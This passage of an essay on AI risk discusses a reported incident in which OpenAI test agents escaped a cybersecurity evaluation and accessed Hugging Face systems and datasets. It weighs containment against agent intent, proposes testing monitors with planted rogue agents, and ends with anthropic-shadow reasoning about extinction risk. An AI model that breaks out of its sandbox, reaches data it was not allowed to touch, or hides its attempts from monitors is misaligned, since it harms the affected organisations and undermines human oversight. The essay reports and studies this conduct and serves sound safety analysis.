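Other observers blame the company much more than the agents. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident", according to the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models seem powerful. Lawfare similarly criticizes OpenAI's disclosure, writing that "The apology doubles as an advertisement". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging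 Face Hack*, calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer accounts that read like plane crash reports.

The harm was limited. Recorded Future notes that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, datasets or software, and that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to cybersecurity tests. But Recorded Future rejects the idea that this was a harmless laboratory accident. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was normal and that the incident would come to be seen as an "inflection point in AI safety".

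Khlaaf is probably right that proper isolation would have stopped this attack. But better isolation can keep the future risk small only if companies maintain it reliably, and only for agents that can work without access to real systems. A coding agent that repairs a live service needs some access. The Foundation for American Innovation disagrees with Khlaaf because it reads the break-in as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that even excellent management of a complex system cannot always prevent.

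The July attack required both poor containment and agents willing to break rules, so the two sides differ more about what happens when containment improves. Developers could test this by counting attempts as well as successful escapes. If well-isolated agents still try to escape as often as before, better containment has reduced the harm without changing the behaviour Cotra worries about. If attempts become rare once tasks are solvable, her first step looks less likely.

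A fall in recorded attempts would be ambiguous, however, because agents may have become better at hiding, as Cotra expects. Companies could measure how often their monitors catch rogue agents by secretly planting test agents that imitate a rogue deployment. A month with few recorded attempts would be fairly reassuring if the monitors caught 95 of 100 planted agents, but would mean little if they caught 20.

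### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Better monitoring cannot fill the record's gap on human extinction, because people can only observe a history in which extinction has not happened, however likely it was.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that this makes people underestimate such risks. Suppose a type of disaster has a probability *P* of happening in some period, and a probability *Q* of killing everyone if it does. Among histories with survivors, the share that includes the disaster is:

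*P*(1 − *Q*) ÷ (1 − *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 90%, the share is about 9%. Survivors who treated that share as the true probability would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher, rejects the claim of bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The main issue is whether survival itself counts as evidence. Suppose *P* is either 50% or 5%, both equally likely at first, and *Q* is 90%. Survivors find no disaster in their past. If they treat their survival as given, the absence of a disaster favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But survival was also more likely under the lower risk (95.5% against 55%), which favours it by a further 1.74 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 1.9 to 1, the same as a calculation that ignores the selection effect. On this view, the apparent bias comes from leaving out the evidence that survival provides.

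In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall concluded from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. They tested several models of the selection effect and found that it was unlikely to change this bound much. They also warned that the bound does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, which would include AI.

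The dispute makes little difference to what the years 2023 to 2026 can show. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction each year, humanity would have a 66% chance of surviving four years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 99.6%. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, it favours the lower risk by only about 1.5 to 1, because four years is so short. The selection effect also matters little for smaller catastrophes. An AI-caused disaster that killed a million people would leave billions of others to record it, so the absence of one so far is evidence of lower risk, though four years is too short for it to be strong evidence.
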